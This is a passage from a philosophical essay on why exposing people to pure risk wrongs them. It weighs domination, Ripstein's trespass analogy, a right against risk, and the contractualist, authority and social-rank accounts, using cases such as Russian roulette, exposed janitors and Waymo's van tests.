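Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the objection that they have the order of explanation backwards. If Carrion's employer already dominated her, as many republicans would say, then it was only using its existing power when it exposed her to a risk. On this view, the wrong lies in the relationship, and the risk is one symptom of it among others, such as an unfair rota.

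Proponents of this argument reply that domination varies in strength and covers some areas of life but not others. Imposing a risk can therefore strengthen existing domination or extend it to a new area, as when an employer that already controls a worker's hours gains control over her health.

This shows that Carrion's employer came to dominate her more than before, but not that exposing her caused the change. The employer's power to send her to any floor became a power over her health when the virus reached San Francisco, so her supervisor's later order used a power that already existed. Unless the employer had to claim some new authority to give the order, the objection seems to succeed in the cleaners' case. This is not a disaster for the account, because an act can be wrong as an abuse of existing power, but Maheshwari and Nyholm wanted to find something distinctively wrong with imposing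 the risk.

They have a better answer in the Chandler case. Waymo did not employ the O'Polkas or sell them anything, and it had no obvious power over them until it brought its vans to their neighbourhood. Pettit requires a dominator's capacity to be more or less ready for use, and a company whose vans are in another state has no such capacity over a family in Arizona. By starting the tests, Waymo both exposed the residents to a risk and put itself in a position to go on exposing them, so in this case the domination does result from imposing the risk.

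### The mugger and passing power

Waymo had power over Chandler for years, but the friend with the revolver has power over you for only a few seconds. Gädeke's argument about muggers suggests that power this brief does not amount to domination.

She imagines a mugger with a gun in a park and asks whom he dominates. If being able to shoot someone is enough for domination, he dominates everyone within range, including a man lying on the grass who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person he points the gun at, then the pointing makes the difference, and that is already interference. Pettit's condition that dominators must know of their power narrows the group to the people the mugger has seen, but it does not distinguish the victim at gunpoint from someone he has merely spotted on a bench.

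Gädeke's solution is to look at what would happen to the mugger afterwards. In a society that punishes muggers, he has only an opportunity, which disappears as soon as a police officer comes round the corner. In a sexist society that tolerates men mugging women, he can rob a woman in front of witnesses and walk away. He then dominates the women he has noticed, but not the men, because he would be punished for robbing a man. He has this power because other people, including bystanders, the police and the courts, let him get away with it. Gädeke also concludes that domination is a position and not an action. If she is right, nobody dominates anyone simply by imposing a risk on them, although people can use a dominating position to impose one.

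Gädeke's account excludes both stock examples, the roulette player and the drunk driver, at least in a country where the police take drunk driving seriously. In the two news stories, the cleaning contractor does dominate its staff if labour law and the job market leave them unable to refuse, and Waymo probably dominates the residents, since Arizona let it run its tests without their agreement.

Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that someone who imposes a risk, such as a terrorist, does not have to do so repeatedly to dominate people. They concede that some brief episodes are not severe enough to be domination and only leave people vulnerable to it later. Pettit goes further and counts even an ordinary mugger as dominating his victim. Gädeke makes the good reply that no institution can prevent every crime. If every criminal opportunity counted as domination, a republic could at most make interference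 unlikely, and its ideal would then be hard to tell apart from freedom as non-interference.

Laborde agrees with Gädeke that muggers do not dominate people where the law works, but she adds a category between full domination and none. In what she calls contingent domination, the law formally protects people, but whether it does so in practice depends on who happens to be around. A police officer who wants to terrorize a black man can do so if his colleagues will cover for him, and perhaps not otherwise. The idea also fits the cleaners quite well, though Laborde has racist and sexist norms in mind. Carrion's employer had a legal duty to keep her safe, but in practice her safety depended on whether a client, a contractor and a supervisor each passed on what they knew.

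Suppose the friend in the roulette case lives somewhere that nobody would punish him for his game. You now have an extra complaint, because he could play again tomorrow and no one would stop him. But if he lives somewhere that would send him to prison for years, your original complaint is no weaker, because he still pointed a gun at your head and pulled the trigger for fun. Since that complaint depends so little on how far society checks his power, domination is probably not the main thing wrong with the game.

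### Children, animals and blanks

Some of the clearest victims of wrongful risk do not fit the account. A parent who smokes in a small flat raises the children's risk of lung cancer. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who usually defends human enhancement, called the experiment "monstrous" because the editing might cause cancer or other genetic problems in healthy babies. The friend with the revolver might play his game on your sleeping dog. All three acts are wrong, but Pettit intends his theory for relations between adults, and it would be odd to object that He Jiankui had reduced the babies' freedom as non-domination.

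Maheshwari and Nyholm offer two replies. The first is that a more general principle, such as one against disregarding others' serious interests, may explain why imposing any of these risks is wrong, and domination is one way of breaching it. The second is that there may be no single explanation, so that imposing some risks is wrong because it dominates people, and imposing others is wrong because it breaches a duty of care. Both replies defend the account by limiting what it explains. But if the game is wrong when the victim is a dog, because the dog might have died, the same reason must apply when the victim is a person. A defender of the account has to show that domination adds something to that reason.

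Maheshwari's later view, that risking an act is wrong because the act itself is wrong, covers all three cases. Risking a dog's death is wrong because killing the dog would be. She also notes that the worse the act, the worse it is to risk it. Her view even applies to Rowe's shooter, who has loaded a blank by mistake, because he believes he is risking a killing. The domination account has trouble explaining why he acts wrongly, since he has no power to kill a man with a gun that cannot fire a bullet. Her suggestion that the two explanations complement each other seems right for the cleaners, who could complain both that they might have caught the virus and that someone else had decided they should take that risk.

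In the Chandler case, Maheshwari and Nyholm treat Mr O'Polka as the person exposed to the risk, but the van nearly hit his ten-year-old son. If Pettit's theory applies only to adults, the boy has no complaint of domination. His parents still have one, because they also used those streets and Waymo had changed what they were choosing when they let him play outside.

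## Harmless trespass and whether risk resembles it

The domination account explains what is wrong with holding power over people more easily than what is wrong with exposing them to a pure risk, one that never harms them. A clear example of a harmless act that is wrong because of who made the decision would help, and Arthur Ripstein, a professor of law and philosophy at the University of Toronto, provides one. He denies that imposing a pure risk in itself wrongs anyone, but his example is still the best model for those who think it does.

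### The nap

In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) describes someone who lets himself into your home while you are out and naps in your bed. He gets past the lock without damaging it, spreads his own sheets over yours and wears a hairnet. If you never find out, you are no worse off than if he had stayed away. He has still clearly wronged you, and most people would want the law to forbid what he did.

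Ripstein argues against Mill's harm principle, which forbids restricting harmless conduct. A few sentences after introducing it, Mill declared each individual sovereign over his own body and mind. Ripstein thinks liberals who take this sovereignty seriously have to give up the harm principle.

Ripstein argues that the harm principle cannot explain why the state may forbid the nap, because the nap does no harm. He thinks a better explanation is that the bed is yours, so you decide who uses it and what for, and the napper decided instead. The same explanation covers your body, which other people may not use without permission even if they are gentle and leave no mark. Following Immanuel Kant, Ripstein uses "independence" to mean that no one else makes these decisions for you. His sovereignty principle allows the state to restrict conduct only to protect people's independence from one another.

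The last step goes well beyond what the nap example shows. One harmless wrong is enough to show that harm is not the only good reason to forbid something, but it doesn't show that independence is the only good reason. The ethics of risk needs only the first conclusion, which is much harder to reject.

A defender of Mill could treat the nap as Finkelstein treats risk and say that it harms you by setting back your interest in controlling who enters your home. But the only sign of this setback is that someone came in without permission, so calling it a harm just redescribes the wrong.

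Changing the principle is more promising. Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that the literature contains many harm principles and that many objections apply to only some of them. Tadros (2011) distinguishes the principle that the state may criminalize only harmful conduct from the principle that it may criminalize conduct only if doing so prevents harm. The nap refutes only the first. If strangers could legally nap in empty houses, people would spend more on locks and worry whenever they went out, so a ban prevents harm.

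However, this explains the ban but not your complaint. In *Retrieving the Idea of a Private Wrong*, the opening chapter of *Private Wrongs* (2016), Ripstein describes the basic claim of someone who sues for a private wrong: "the defendant is not allowed to do that to me". You would say this to the napper, without mentioning how anxious other householders might become if everyone did the same.

### Using and damaging

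Ripstein (2011) describes two ways of violating independence in *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies*. Both concern what he calls your means, which are the body, abilities and property you can use to pursue your purposes.

One way to wrong someone is to use their means without their permission, even for a good purpose or by honest mistake. Someone who walks across your land believing it is his own still trespasses, and someone who mistakes your raincoat for his and takes it home has to give it back because it is still yours.

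The other way someone can wrong you is to damage your means by using his own too dangerously. Here it does matter what he should have foreseen. A driver who could not have foreseen any danger to you has not wronged you, even if he injures you.

Ripstein has a good reason for treating the two differently. Everyone can keep off everyone else's property at the same time, so a ban on using other people's things can be absolute. But people can't do much with their own things without side effects on others, such as noise, smoke and the occasional accident, so a ban on all side effects would leave them unable to use what they own. The law therefore prohibits side effects only when they are excessive, given that the neighbours all want to use their land too, or when they come from a kind of conduct that is too likely to injure people.

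The famous Minnesota lawsuit *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910) is hard to classify. A crew kept a steamship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court made the shipowner pay, though the crew had acted sensibly. Ripstein (2007), in *Tort Law in a Liberal State*, treats this as a trespass, so the shipowner had to pay for using someone else's dock. Keating (2007), in *Personal Inviolability and "Private Law"*, thinks instead that the shipowner did nothing wrong but still had to pay for a harm it had reasonably inflicted.

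Independence resembles Pettit's freedom as non-domination. Ripstein starts from the idea that no person is in charge of another, and connects it with the Roman description of a free person as *sui iuris*, roughly "one's own master". But the napper wrongs you by doing something, and he need not have lasting power over you. The nap is therefore a better model than the kindly master for explaining why the act of imposing a risk is wrong.

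### Where the authority comes from

The political theorist Colin Bird replied to Ripstein in *Harm versus sovereignty* (2007), and Ripstein responded in *Legal moralism and the harm principle* (2007). Legal moralism is the view that the state may forbid conduct simply because it is immoral. Anyone who gives up the harm principle has to worry about this view, because a state that may ban harmless naps might seem free to ban harmless blasphemy. The sovereignty principle rules that out, since a blasphemer neither uses nor damages anything that belongs to someone else. But if that is why the law may not forbid blasphemy, it will be hard to object to people who endanger you without touching your body or property.

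Tadros thinks that a theory of what the state may criminalize needs both harm and sovereignty. Suppose you drag a woman back from an icy river as she is about to jump in to save a stranger. You have probably left her better off, so the harm principle can't easily explain why the law could forbid this. The sovereignty principle can, because the choice was hers. But the sovereignty principle lets the state prevent harm only where someone has interfered with another person's sovereignty. Tadros finds this especially unattractive for those who lack the capacity for sovereignty. The law should protect babies from injury because injuries are bad for them, whether or not they can set purposes of their own. The domination account ran into the same problem in the case of He Jiankui's twins.

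Tadros also doubts Ripstein's claim that anyone who touches an unconscious woman takes over her powers. He points out that someone in a coma has no power to do anything. Ripstein could reply that your authority over your body doesn't lapse when you fall asleep, just as your coat is still yours while it hangs in the wardrobe. That seems right, and a theory that denied it could hardly explain why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeper. But the reply appeals to authority instead of powers, so Ripstein needs to explain where the authority comes from.

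The legal philosopher John Gardner challenged Ripstein's account of an owner's authority. An owner can change what other people are obliged to do just by saying so, a remarkable power for one person to have over others. Joseph Raz argued that authority is normally legitimate when it helps the people under it do what they already have good reason to do. A ship's captain might accept a harbour pilot's orders on this basis. Ripstein thinks property is different because there is no independent fact about what other people should do with your bed, so your decision binds them simply because you made it. In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, Gardner accepts that even an owner's foolish decisions can bind others, but thinks the system that gives her this authority still needs a defence.

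Gardner offers a defence of private property based on Raz. Private property lets people leave good homes empty and farm land until it is exhausted, but a well-designed system may still lead people to treat things more wisely than any alternative would. Gardner compares this with the defence of democracy as the least bad way of limiting misrule. He doesn't think appealing to the owner's freedom adds much. If she can decide who enters her garden, she has more options and everyone else has fewer, and he sees no reason to expect her gain to be worth more than their loss. When the owner is a corporation, its freedom has no value of its own.

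In a review of *Private Wrongs*, Kornhauser (2016) raises a related problem. A trespasser wrongfully interferes with an owner's interest in land, but the rules of trespass settle what that interest includes. Ripstein therefore needs some independent ground for saying where a property right begins and ends. In Scotland, for example, the law lets anyone walk responsibly across most open land. A hiker who leaves no trace on a hillside there has wronged nobody, while the same walk might be a trespass in England.

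If Gardner is right, defending a right against being put at risk means asking whether people would treat one another better if everyone had it. The nap example does not help answer that question. If Kornhauser is right, existing law cannot settle whether there is such a right either, because legislators could add one.

Both arguments are much stronger against property rights than against rights over the body. Gardner leaves the body aside, saying that nobody owns her body and that rights over it need separate justifications. Almost nobody would think that your right to decide who touches you depends on whether having that right leads to better decisions about touching. Most people who object to a risk are worried about their bodies or their children's, so a defender of the analogy would do better to compare risk with an unwanted touch than with a trespasser's nap.

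### What Ripstein says about negligence

*Private Wrongs* divides most private wrongs into use-based wrongs, such as trespass and battery, and damage-based wrongs, such as careless car accidents. According to the University of Toronto's summary of the book, negligent people injure others by imposing risks that are inconsistent with their independence. Ripstein thinks the wrong requires an injury as well as such a risk. He says explicitly in the 2011 article that someone who uses his own things dangerously does no wrong unless he injures another person's body or property.

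The opening chapter of Ripstein's book describes a pedestrian who is hit by a texting driver just before three other texting drivers pass by. All four drivers were equally careless, but on his account only the first wronged her. He is writing about what private people owe one another, so the police could still fine the other three, even though the pedestrian has no complaint of her own against them.

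Ripstein's reason is that someone whose means are merely put at risk can still use them as she sees fit. This looks weak, because the napper also left you free to use your bed as you liked, and you still have a complaint against him. Presumably Ripstein would say that you can object to the napper because he used your bed, whether or not this affected your own use of it. The texting drivers used only their own cars and phones, so they could wrong the pedestrian only through what those things did to her. Whether risk resembles trespass therefore depends on whether people who impose risks use something that belongs to those they endanger.

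Ripstein denies that you have a right that your means be secure, but a few pages later he says you are entitled to "the security of your means". The denial seems to be his considered view, because he explains it by saying that you have a right only that others not damage your means by acting in characteristically damaging ways. Still, an opponent could build on the later phrase, arguing that if you are entitled to security against other people's conduct, someone who endangers you has already reduced that security.

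Ripstein's view that wrongs do not come in degrees is another obstacle for this opponent. He compares being a wrongdoer to being an uncle, which someone either is or isn't. An injury gives the law a clear event at which a wrong can begin, but risks run from one in six to less than one in a billion, with no obvious point at which a person starts to be wronged.

The law fits Ripstein's view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes negligence as careless injury. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) want to abolish the requirement of harm. They find it incoherent that someone can breach a legal duty of care without consequence in law, and they argue that exposing another person to an unreasonable and foreseeable risk morally wrongs that person. The remedies they consider include punitive damages, making the defendant hand over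 any profit, and damages based on the size of the risk. They also consider nominal damages, which would treat a near miss like a harmless trespass, for which courts award a token sum.

In *The Real Gist of Negligence*, Nicholas McBride, an academic lawyer, distinguishes whether someone has committed the tort of negligence from whether the other person can sue for it. Damage is plainly necessary for suing, but he thinks careless people can commit the tort without doing any. On his view, the three drivers who missed the pedestrian may have wronged her too, even though she cannot take them to court. Keating, by contrast, thinks that risk, like pollution, is not wrongful in itself, and that people who cause serious harm must sometimes repair it even if they did nothing wrong.

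Courts also have practical reasons to turn away people who suffered only a near miss. Near misses are extremely common, and it is often hard to prove how dangerous they were. The law's requirement of an injury is therefore weak evidence that nobody is wronged without one.

### A right against risk

David McCarthy, whose case of the borrowed medicine came up earlier, thinks people do have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. As with the medicine, there can be good reasons to infringe this right, but someone who infringes it may owe compensation. He has suggested that our liability practices reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose. Toby Handfield and Trevor Pisciotta defend this idea in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (2005).

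The suggestion is surprising, because most careless people pay nothing and an unlucky few pay a lot. Suppose 1,000 careless drivers each expose a different pedestrian to a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury that costs $100,000. Each risk has an expected cost of $100, so if drivers were liable for risks, each would owe his pedestrian $100, for a total of $100,000. Under the present law, on average one driver injures someone and pays her $100,000, and the other 999 pay nothing. The expected total is the same. And before anyone knows who will be injured, a driver's promise to pay for any injury he causes is worth about $100 to the pedestrian he endangers. So making only the drivers who injure someone pay could be a practical way of charging all of them for the risks they impose.

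Ripstein and the legal philosopher Stephen Perry had objected that closely related ideas are incompatible with central features of negligence law. Handfield and Pisciotta argue that these objections fail against McCarthy's version, and that his theory is also a promising guide to reforming the law. If they are right, the law is compatible with a right against risk. But it is also compatible with Ripstein's view that people have a right only against careless injury, so its compatibility with McCarthy's right does not show that the right exists.

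The nap does not help McCarthy much either. An obligation to compensate people for risks should grow with the probability and size of the harm, and would disappear if there were no danger. But your complaint against the napper does not depend on danger. If people have a right against risk, it is probably because they have an interest in not being hurt, and that interest cannot explain what was wrong with the nap.

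### Two bullets and a gun

Suppose that while you are away and nobody is about, a man fires at a target on the far side of your land, and his bullet passes over the end of your garden and hits the target. He has endangered no one, but he has used your garden as part of his shooting range, much as the napper used your bed as his own. The Supreme Court of Montana took a similar view in *Herrin v. Sutherland* (1925), when it held that a man who fired a shotgun over someone else's land had committed at least a technical trespass. If the bullet had strayed over your garden by accident, Ripstein would have to say that the man did not wrong you, because he was not using the garden for anything and the bullet damaged nothing.

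Now suppose you are at home, leaning on the fence, and the bullet passes just outside your property, a few inches from your head. Almost anyone would agree that this is far worse than the first shot. Yet the man has neither used nor damaged anything of yours, so on Ripstein's account he has not wronged you. McCarthy can say that the man wronged you because he put you in danger, and that the first shot infringed no right against risk.

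The first shot is a trespass that endangers no one. The second is dangerous but isn't a trespass, so whatever is wrong with it must be something else. Nearly crossing a boundary is not usually a wrong, so it doesn't help to reply that the second bullet nearly crossed the boundary of your body. A man who walks along the outside of your fence has nearly trespassed, and you have no complaint against him. The bullet is different because of the harm it would have done if it had crossed.

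In the last case, a man aims a loaded gun at you but never fires. If you see him, he has threatened you, and the law of assault covers some such threats. If you are asleep, he has neither used nor damaged anything of yours. For McCarthy, the seriousness of your complaint should depend on how likely the gun was to go off. It might have been quite likely to go off if the man was drunk, and very unlikely to if he was sober and did not intend to fire.

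Ripstein's basic idea is that no person is in charge of another. As Gardner points out, being in charge of someone could mean several things, including having authority over them, owning them or being responsible for them. Ripstein mainly means authority, and the man with the gun had no authority over whether you lived, only the ability to kill you. If that ability was unchecked, the power-based account can find a complaint here that Ripstein's cannot, though only about the man's power.

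The friend with the revolver does pull the trigger. If the barrel touches your head, Ripstein can call that an unauthorized touching, but that is hardly the main thing wrong with the game. The main wrong is more plausibly that the friend uses you, since his game needs a living person in the bed. The drunk driver has no use for the pedestrian and would have preferred an empty road. Elizabeth O'Polka's remark about the beta test also sounds like a complaint about being used, since Waymo wanted to learn how its vans handled real streets and the people on them.

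If this counts as use in Ripstein's sense, some pure risks resemble trespass. But people use one another's presence all the time without asking. A street musician needs passers-by, and a novelist may go to a café to study the other customers. Neither wrongs anyone, because neither takes over a body or anything else that belongs to another person. The friend doesn't do this either, unless he touches you. He differs from the musician mainly in that he might kill you, so the danger must explain most of why his act is wrong.

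### Lighting a fire

If imposing a risk wronged people in the same way as a trespass, nobody could light a fire to keep warm without permission from everyone downwind. A little of the smoke enters the neighbour's lungs, and there is a tiny chance that a spark will burn her house down. The smoke would be a trespass if every boundary crossing is one, however slight, and the chance of a spark would be one too if a possible crossing counts as much as an actual one.

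The philosopher David Sobel raised this worry against libertarians who think that each person fully owns herself. He calls it the conflation problem, because their view treats trivial boundary crossings like serious ones, and the mere risk of a crossing like an actual crossing. If people have the same protection against a speck of soot as against a broken arm, that protection cannot be both strong enough to forbid breaking the arm and weak enough to allow the fire that produces the soot.

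One possible solution is to count only risks above a threshold as wrongs. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury. Someone could then do ten separate things, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of seriously injuring you. Your overall chance of injury would be 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,000, which is five times the threshold, yet none of the ten acts would count as a wrong. The level of the threshold also needs a justification, and the nap example doesn't provide one, because what was wrong with the nap had nothing to do with the probability of harm.

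Another option is to make the right stronger for graver and likelier harms. This gives much more sensible results, but the severity and likelihood of the harm now explain them, as they presumably would in McCarthy's theory, and the crossing of a boundary does not. A third option is to say that lighting the fire is pro tanto wrong and that the need for warmth outweighs the wrong. But then almost everyone would be slightly wronging their neighbours all day, and calling a risk a wrong would tell us very little about whether anyone should object to it.

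Ripstein avoids the problem by treating smoke and sparks as side effects. He can then ask whether they are excessive among neighbours who all want to use their land, and those from an ordinary fire are not. But he can do this only because he does not think that imposing a risk is like trespassing. Anyone who argues from the nap to the wrongness of pure risks cannot use this solution without giving up the comparison between risk and trespass.

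The nap shows that an act can wrong someone who is no worse off and never finds out about it, so the fact that nothing happened to the sleeper does not prove that he has no complaint. But it does not show that exposing him to a risk wrongs him in this way. He would also need a right over his own safety like your right over your bed. McCarthy and Ripstein could agree about the nap and still disagree about risk, because McCarthy thinks people have a right against it and Ripstein thinks they do not.

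## Claimed authority and social rank: two other relational accounts

If the friend with the revolver wrongs the sleeper in the way the napper wrongs a householder, the sleeper must have some say over his safety that the friend has ignored. Rahul Kumar and John Oberdiek try to explain that say without asking how much power the friend has or whether anyone constrains it. Niko Kolodny cares about power, but mainly because it can make one person rank below another.

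### What you may expect of a driver

Kumar thinks the drunk driver wrongs the pedestrian simply by taking her life in his hands, even if only briefly and even if he misses her. He explains this through contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. As Maheshwari and Nyholm describe Kumar's argument, the pedestrian can legitimately expect drivers to keep the risk to her within acceptable limits. A driver who culpably exceeds those limits fails to recognize her as someone he owes that much care.

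The limits presumably depend on what each side would have to put up with. People who aren't allowed to drive drunk have to pay for a taxi or sleep on a friend's sofa, whereas letting them drive would kill some pedestrians. A pedestrian could therefore reasonably reject a principle that allowed drunk driving. She would have a much weaker case against letting sober people drive at thirty miles an hour, since she probably relies on buses and ambulances herself.

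On this account, the person at risk need not have any relationship with whoever endangers them, or even be alive yet. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that a policy can wrong people in the further future by putting their interests at risk. Such policies often affect who is born, so the people who live with the danger might not have existed otherwise. That makes it hard for them to claim that the policy left them worse off, but they can still claim that somebody breached a duty to them.

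Maheshwari and Nyholm object that taking someone's life in your hands plays no part in Kumar's explanation, since the driver does wrong by exceeding a limit, not by controlling the pedestrian's fate. Kumar could reply that he meant the phrase only as a vivid description of a serious risk. But the objection does identify a gap. The dam owner who could flood the farmer's valley whenever she liked, but keeps the dam in perfect repair, may never exceed any acceptable limit of risk. Unless contractualism also provides a principle against holding such power, the farmer has no complaint. The careless operator in the next valley, by contrast, clearly wrongs the people below him. Kumar's account therefore explains what is wrong with exposing people to danger, which is difficult to explain on the domination account, but it explains little about what is wrong with having the power to expose them.

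### Deciding for someone else

Before asking which risks are unjustified, Oberdiek asks why exposing someone to a risk needs a justification at all. Negligence law assumes that it does, since there could be no unjustified risks if nobody ever had to justify one. He answers that anyone who imposes a risk on another person claims authority over that person's life. When the risk is wrongful, the person imposing it acts on the mistaken presumption that this authority is his, when it belongs to the person at risk.

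This explanation fits the roulette game well. If anyone may decide that you will run a one-in-six chance of dying tonight, it is you, and the friend decided for you. It also covers the bullet that narrowly misses you outside your fence, which Ripstein's account could not count as a wrong. Oberdiek can say that the man who fired it made a decision about your life that was yours to make.

"Authority" is an odd word for what the drunk driver claims, since he gives no orders and may not be thinking about the pedestrian. Oberdiek uses "risk imposition" to cover both inadvertent and intentional risks, so the claim must lie in people's actions, not their thoughts. Someone who parks across your drive treats it as his to block, even if he hasn't noticed that it is a drive. The friend with the revolver acts as if he had a right to play his game, though he may know that he doesn't.

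On this reading, the account is plausible but doesn't explain very much. A thief also acts as if it were up to him what happens to your wallet. And if the friend's revolver had a thousand chambers instead of six, he would still be deciding for you that you should run a risk of death, but he would wrong you less because the odds of death would be lower. Every driver makes some decisions about pedestrians' safety, so Oberdiek also needs a way to tell which of them a driver may make, and Kumar's acceptable limits are an obvious candidate.

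### When the power is real

Maheshwari and Nyholm's main objection is that some people who impose risks actually have power and do not merely presume to have it. Carrion's employers, for example, held positions that allowed them to send her to a floor where she might catch a virus. Maheshwari and Nyholm think Oberdiek still has to explain what is wrong with using power that one has.

Much depends on what kind of power Maheshwari and Nyholm mean. Oberdiek can accept that the contractor was able to send Carrion to any floor, and even that her contract required her to go. He can still deny that the contractor had any right to decide, without telling her, that she should risk an infection. The presumption would then be mistaken after all. Maheshwari and Nyholm can't easily disagree, because they too think the employers' power was problematic.

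But their objection does show that correcting the presumption would not be enough. Suppose the contractor came to agree that such decisions were Carrion's to make, but could still send her wherever it liked. She would depend on it not changing its mind, much as a slave depends on a kindly master's mood. Oberdiek's account does not explain this complaint, which is about the contractor's power over her.

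Depending on someone else's decision is not always objectionable, though, and property is a familiar example. *Liberty, Equality, Authority* (Owens 2026) begins with John Locke's claim that people are naturally free to act without "depending upon the will of any other man". Locke thought people would have possessions even in this natural state, before any government. But someone who owns the field next to yours can invite you in or order you off as he pleases, so in that respect you depend on his will. You can order him off your field too, but if his is twice as big, he controls access to twice as much land. People have a similar power over their own bodies, since someone who has let you touch them can change what you may do just by telling you to stop.

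Owens distinguishes the authority to give commands from an owner's power to tell you to leave. When an owner tells you to leave, you still decide for yourself whether you have to go, and it is your fault if you get that wrong. But if a judge with authority over the dispute rules against you, you have to comply even if you know the ruling is mistaken, and the blame for the mistake passes to the judge. You lose what Owens calls "liberty", the right to act on your own knowledge of what you are obliged to do. Governments, parents and employers have this kind of authority. He argues that adults have a special reason to object to it, because they want others to hold them responsible for their actions and not treat them like children. Its justification has to come from the need to settle disagreements.

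By this standard, Carrion's supervisor had authority over her in the full sense. He told her which floor to clean, and it was not her job to judge the order. Owens allows that even legitimate orders have limits, but Carrion could hardly tell whether this one exceeded them when nobody had mentioned the virus. But Waymo gave the O'Polkas no orders. It drove its own vans on public streets, and the danger to their son was a side effect. The friend and the drunk driver gave no orders either. The language of authority is therefore most literal in the cleaners' case and closer to a metaphor in the two stock examples.

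### Ranking below another person

Carrion's supervisor could give her orders, but she could not give him any. Kolodny thinks people have a claim against such inequalities when they place one person beneath another. He defends this idea in his book *The Pecking Order* (2023), and in an essay of the same name (2024) he calls the value at stake "noninferiority".

Philosophers usually trace a complaint either to someone's failure to improve your situation, for instance by keeping you safer, or to an invasion of your body or property. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, argues that these explanations leave "a stubborn residue" of common political beliefs unexplained. His main example is the state. Many people think that even a state that gave everyone the help they are owed and never violated anyone's rights would have to justify its power over them. Kolodny's explanation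 is that the state sets some people above others, because it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, finds this explanation compelling.

One person can rank above another by having more power, more authority or more regard. Kolodny uses "regard" to mean favourable treatment from others, such as respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve one's interests. His *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* adds that the relationship has to be ongoing, that one party has to be identifiable as the higher, and that both have to be individual human beings, not organizations.

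Many inequalities that meet these conditions are harmless. Kolodny's extreme cases of inferiority are bondage and caste, and he describes "tempering factors" that make a relationship less like them. An inequality matters less, or not at all, if it is brief, easy to escape or limited in scope, or if the two people are equals in some other recognized relationship. For example, a woman may take orders from her neighbour at work but have the same vote as he does on the town council.

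Few people can escape the state, so Kolodny proposes further factors for officials. Impersonal reasons must justify officials' power, and officials must use it only for those reasons. Their decisions must apply to them as well as to everyone else. Citizens must have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions, and officials must answer to citizens in a way that citizens don't have to answer to officials. Sharp points out that equal influence does little by itself, since a million bondsmen who elected their next master would still be in bondage. He thinks Kolodny can reply that the factors work in combination.

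Some of these factors also matter for risk. A manager who spent the night on the same floor as the cleaners would be less clearly their superior than one who stayed home and sent them there.

### Why Kolodny prefers rank to domination

Kolodny thinks republicans share his concern but misdescribe it. He takes their talk of mastery, servitude and despotism to refer to subordination to another person, not merely exposure to another will. He also objects that republicans worry about mere possibilities and that their account makes domination inescapable. In *Replies*, he calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam", part of which is a wish to be insulated from invasion. He suggests there that if Gädeke's version of republicanism escapes his criticisms, it is because it is really about inferiority.

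That is a reasonable reading of her argument about muggers. Women rank below men in a society that lets men rob them, but a mugger who has to run from the police doesn't outrank anyone.

Pettit rejects the point about words. He replies that a master is someone who has power over others, and that someone in servitude is at the mercy of that power. Once everyone knows about the power, the master will probably rank higher too, but Pettit thinks the slave's more prominent complaint will be about vulnerability. He seems to be right in cases of risk, since the farmer below the dam has more reason to worry about the water than about his social standing.

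Sharp's more fundamental objection is that Kolodny does not identify an interest that explains why ranking below someone is bad in itself. A claim that others should improve your situation, by contrast, rests on a familiar interest, such as your interest in a flourishing life. It is also not obvious that being under someone's power and receiving less courtesy belong to the same category. Wilson (2024) is more sympathetic in his review, which is also titled *The Pecking Order*. He thinks variety in egalitarian concerns is no defect in a theory, and that Kolodny shows why inequality matters by showing how much people already care about it. That concern is some evidence that inequality matters, but someone who doubts this could instead give up a few of the political beliefs that reflect it.

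### Companies and secret risks

Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a person below an organization. Waymo therefore could not be the O'Polkas' superior, however much danger it created for them. In the case of the state, he looks at the officials who make its decisions, and he could do the same for companies. If a chief executive could decide alone whether to test vans on a family's street, she might rank above the family. But she might never have heard of them, and it would be hard to say that they had an ongoing relationship.

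If she lets a board of twelve decide by majority vote instead, it is less clear that any one person ranks above the family, but the vans are as dangerous as before and the family has no more say. For Pettit, the change makes no difference, because the company is itself an agent and can dominate people. That is the more plausible view if the complaint is about who controls the danger.

Even the janitors did not always have a single identifiable superior responsible for the risk. A supervisor at 555 California Street might have known no more about the infection there than they did. Elena Icardi, one of the critics Kolodny answers in *Replies*, argues that on Gädeke's account, power can be objectionable even where there is no "identifiable superior individual". The janitors' case may be an example.

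Secrecy is another difficulty because, on Pettit's reading of Kolodny, greater power becomes subordination only if the people involved register it. The stronger party can do so by using the power or by endorsing it, for example by accepting placating gifts. The weaker party can do so by submitting, out of fear or out of gratitude that the power has gone unused. The sleeper notices nothing, so the roulette game cannot make him inferior. Carrion's case is different because, although she did not know about the possible infection, she knew that her supervisor could direct where she went.

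Pettit may be reading Kolodny too strictly. Valliere, in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, cites Kolodny's book to support the idea that people who discovered an inferiority they had not noticed might still complain about the time before they found out. If so, secrecy alone does not rule out the sleeper's case. The game would still fail Kolodny's test, because it is over in seconds and the two men are otherwise friends, so rank is not what is wrong with it. Kolodny could still object to the game on other grounds, since he also recognizes claims to physical safety and rights against invasion.

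### Two separate complaints

Pettit concludes that domination and subordination are distinct complaints, and that neither is a confused version of the other. Slavery and caste are wrong for several reasons at once, so both sides can use them as examples without showing which reason is fundamental.

Pettit illustrates the difference between subordination and domination with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, Pettit argues, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her, perhaps even regretting his power. Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to be cowed. Neither change would end the domination. This argument relies on Pettit's strict reading of Kolodny, but it carries over well to risk, since a cleaner who stops feeling inferior to her supervisor is no safer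 on a contaminated floor.

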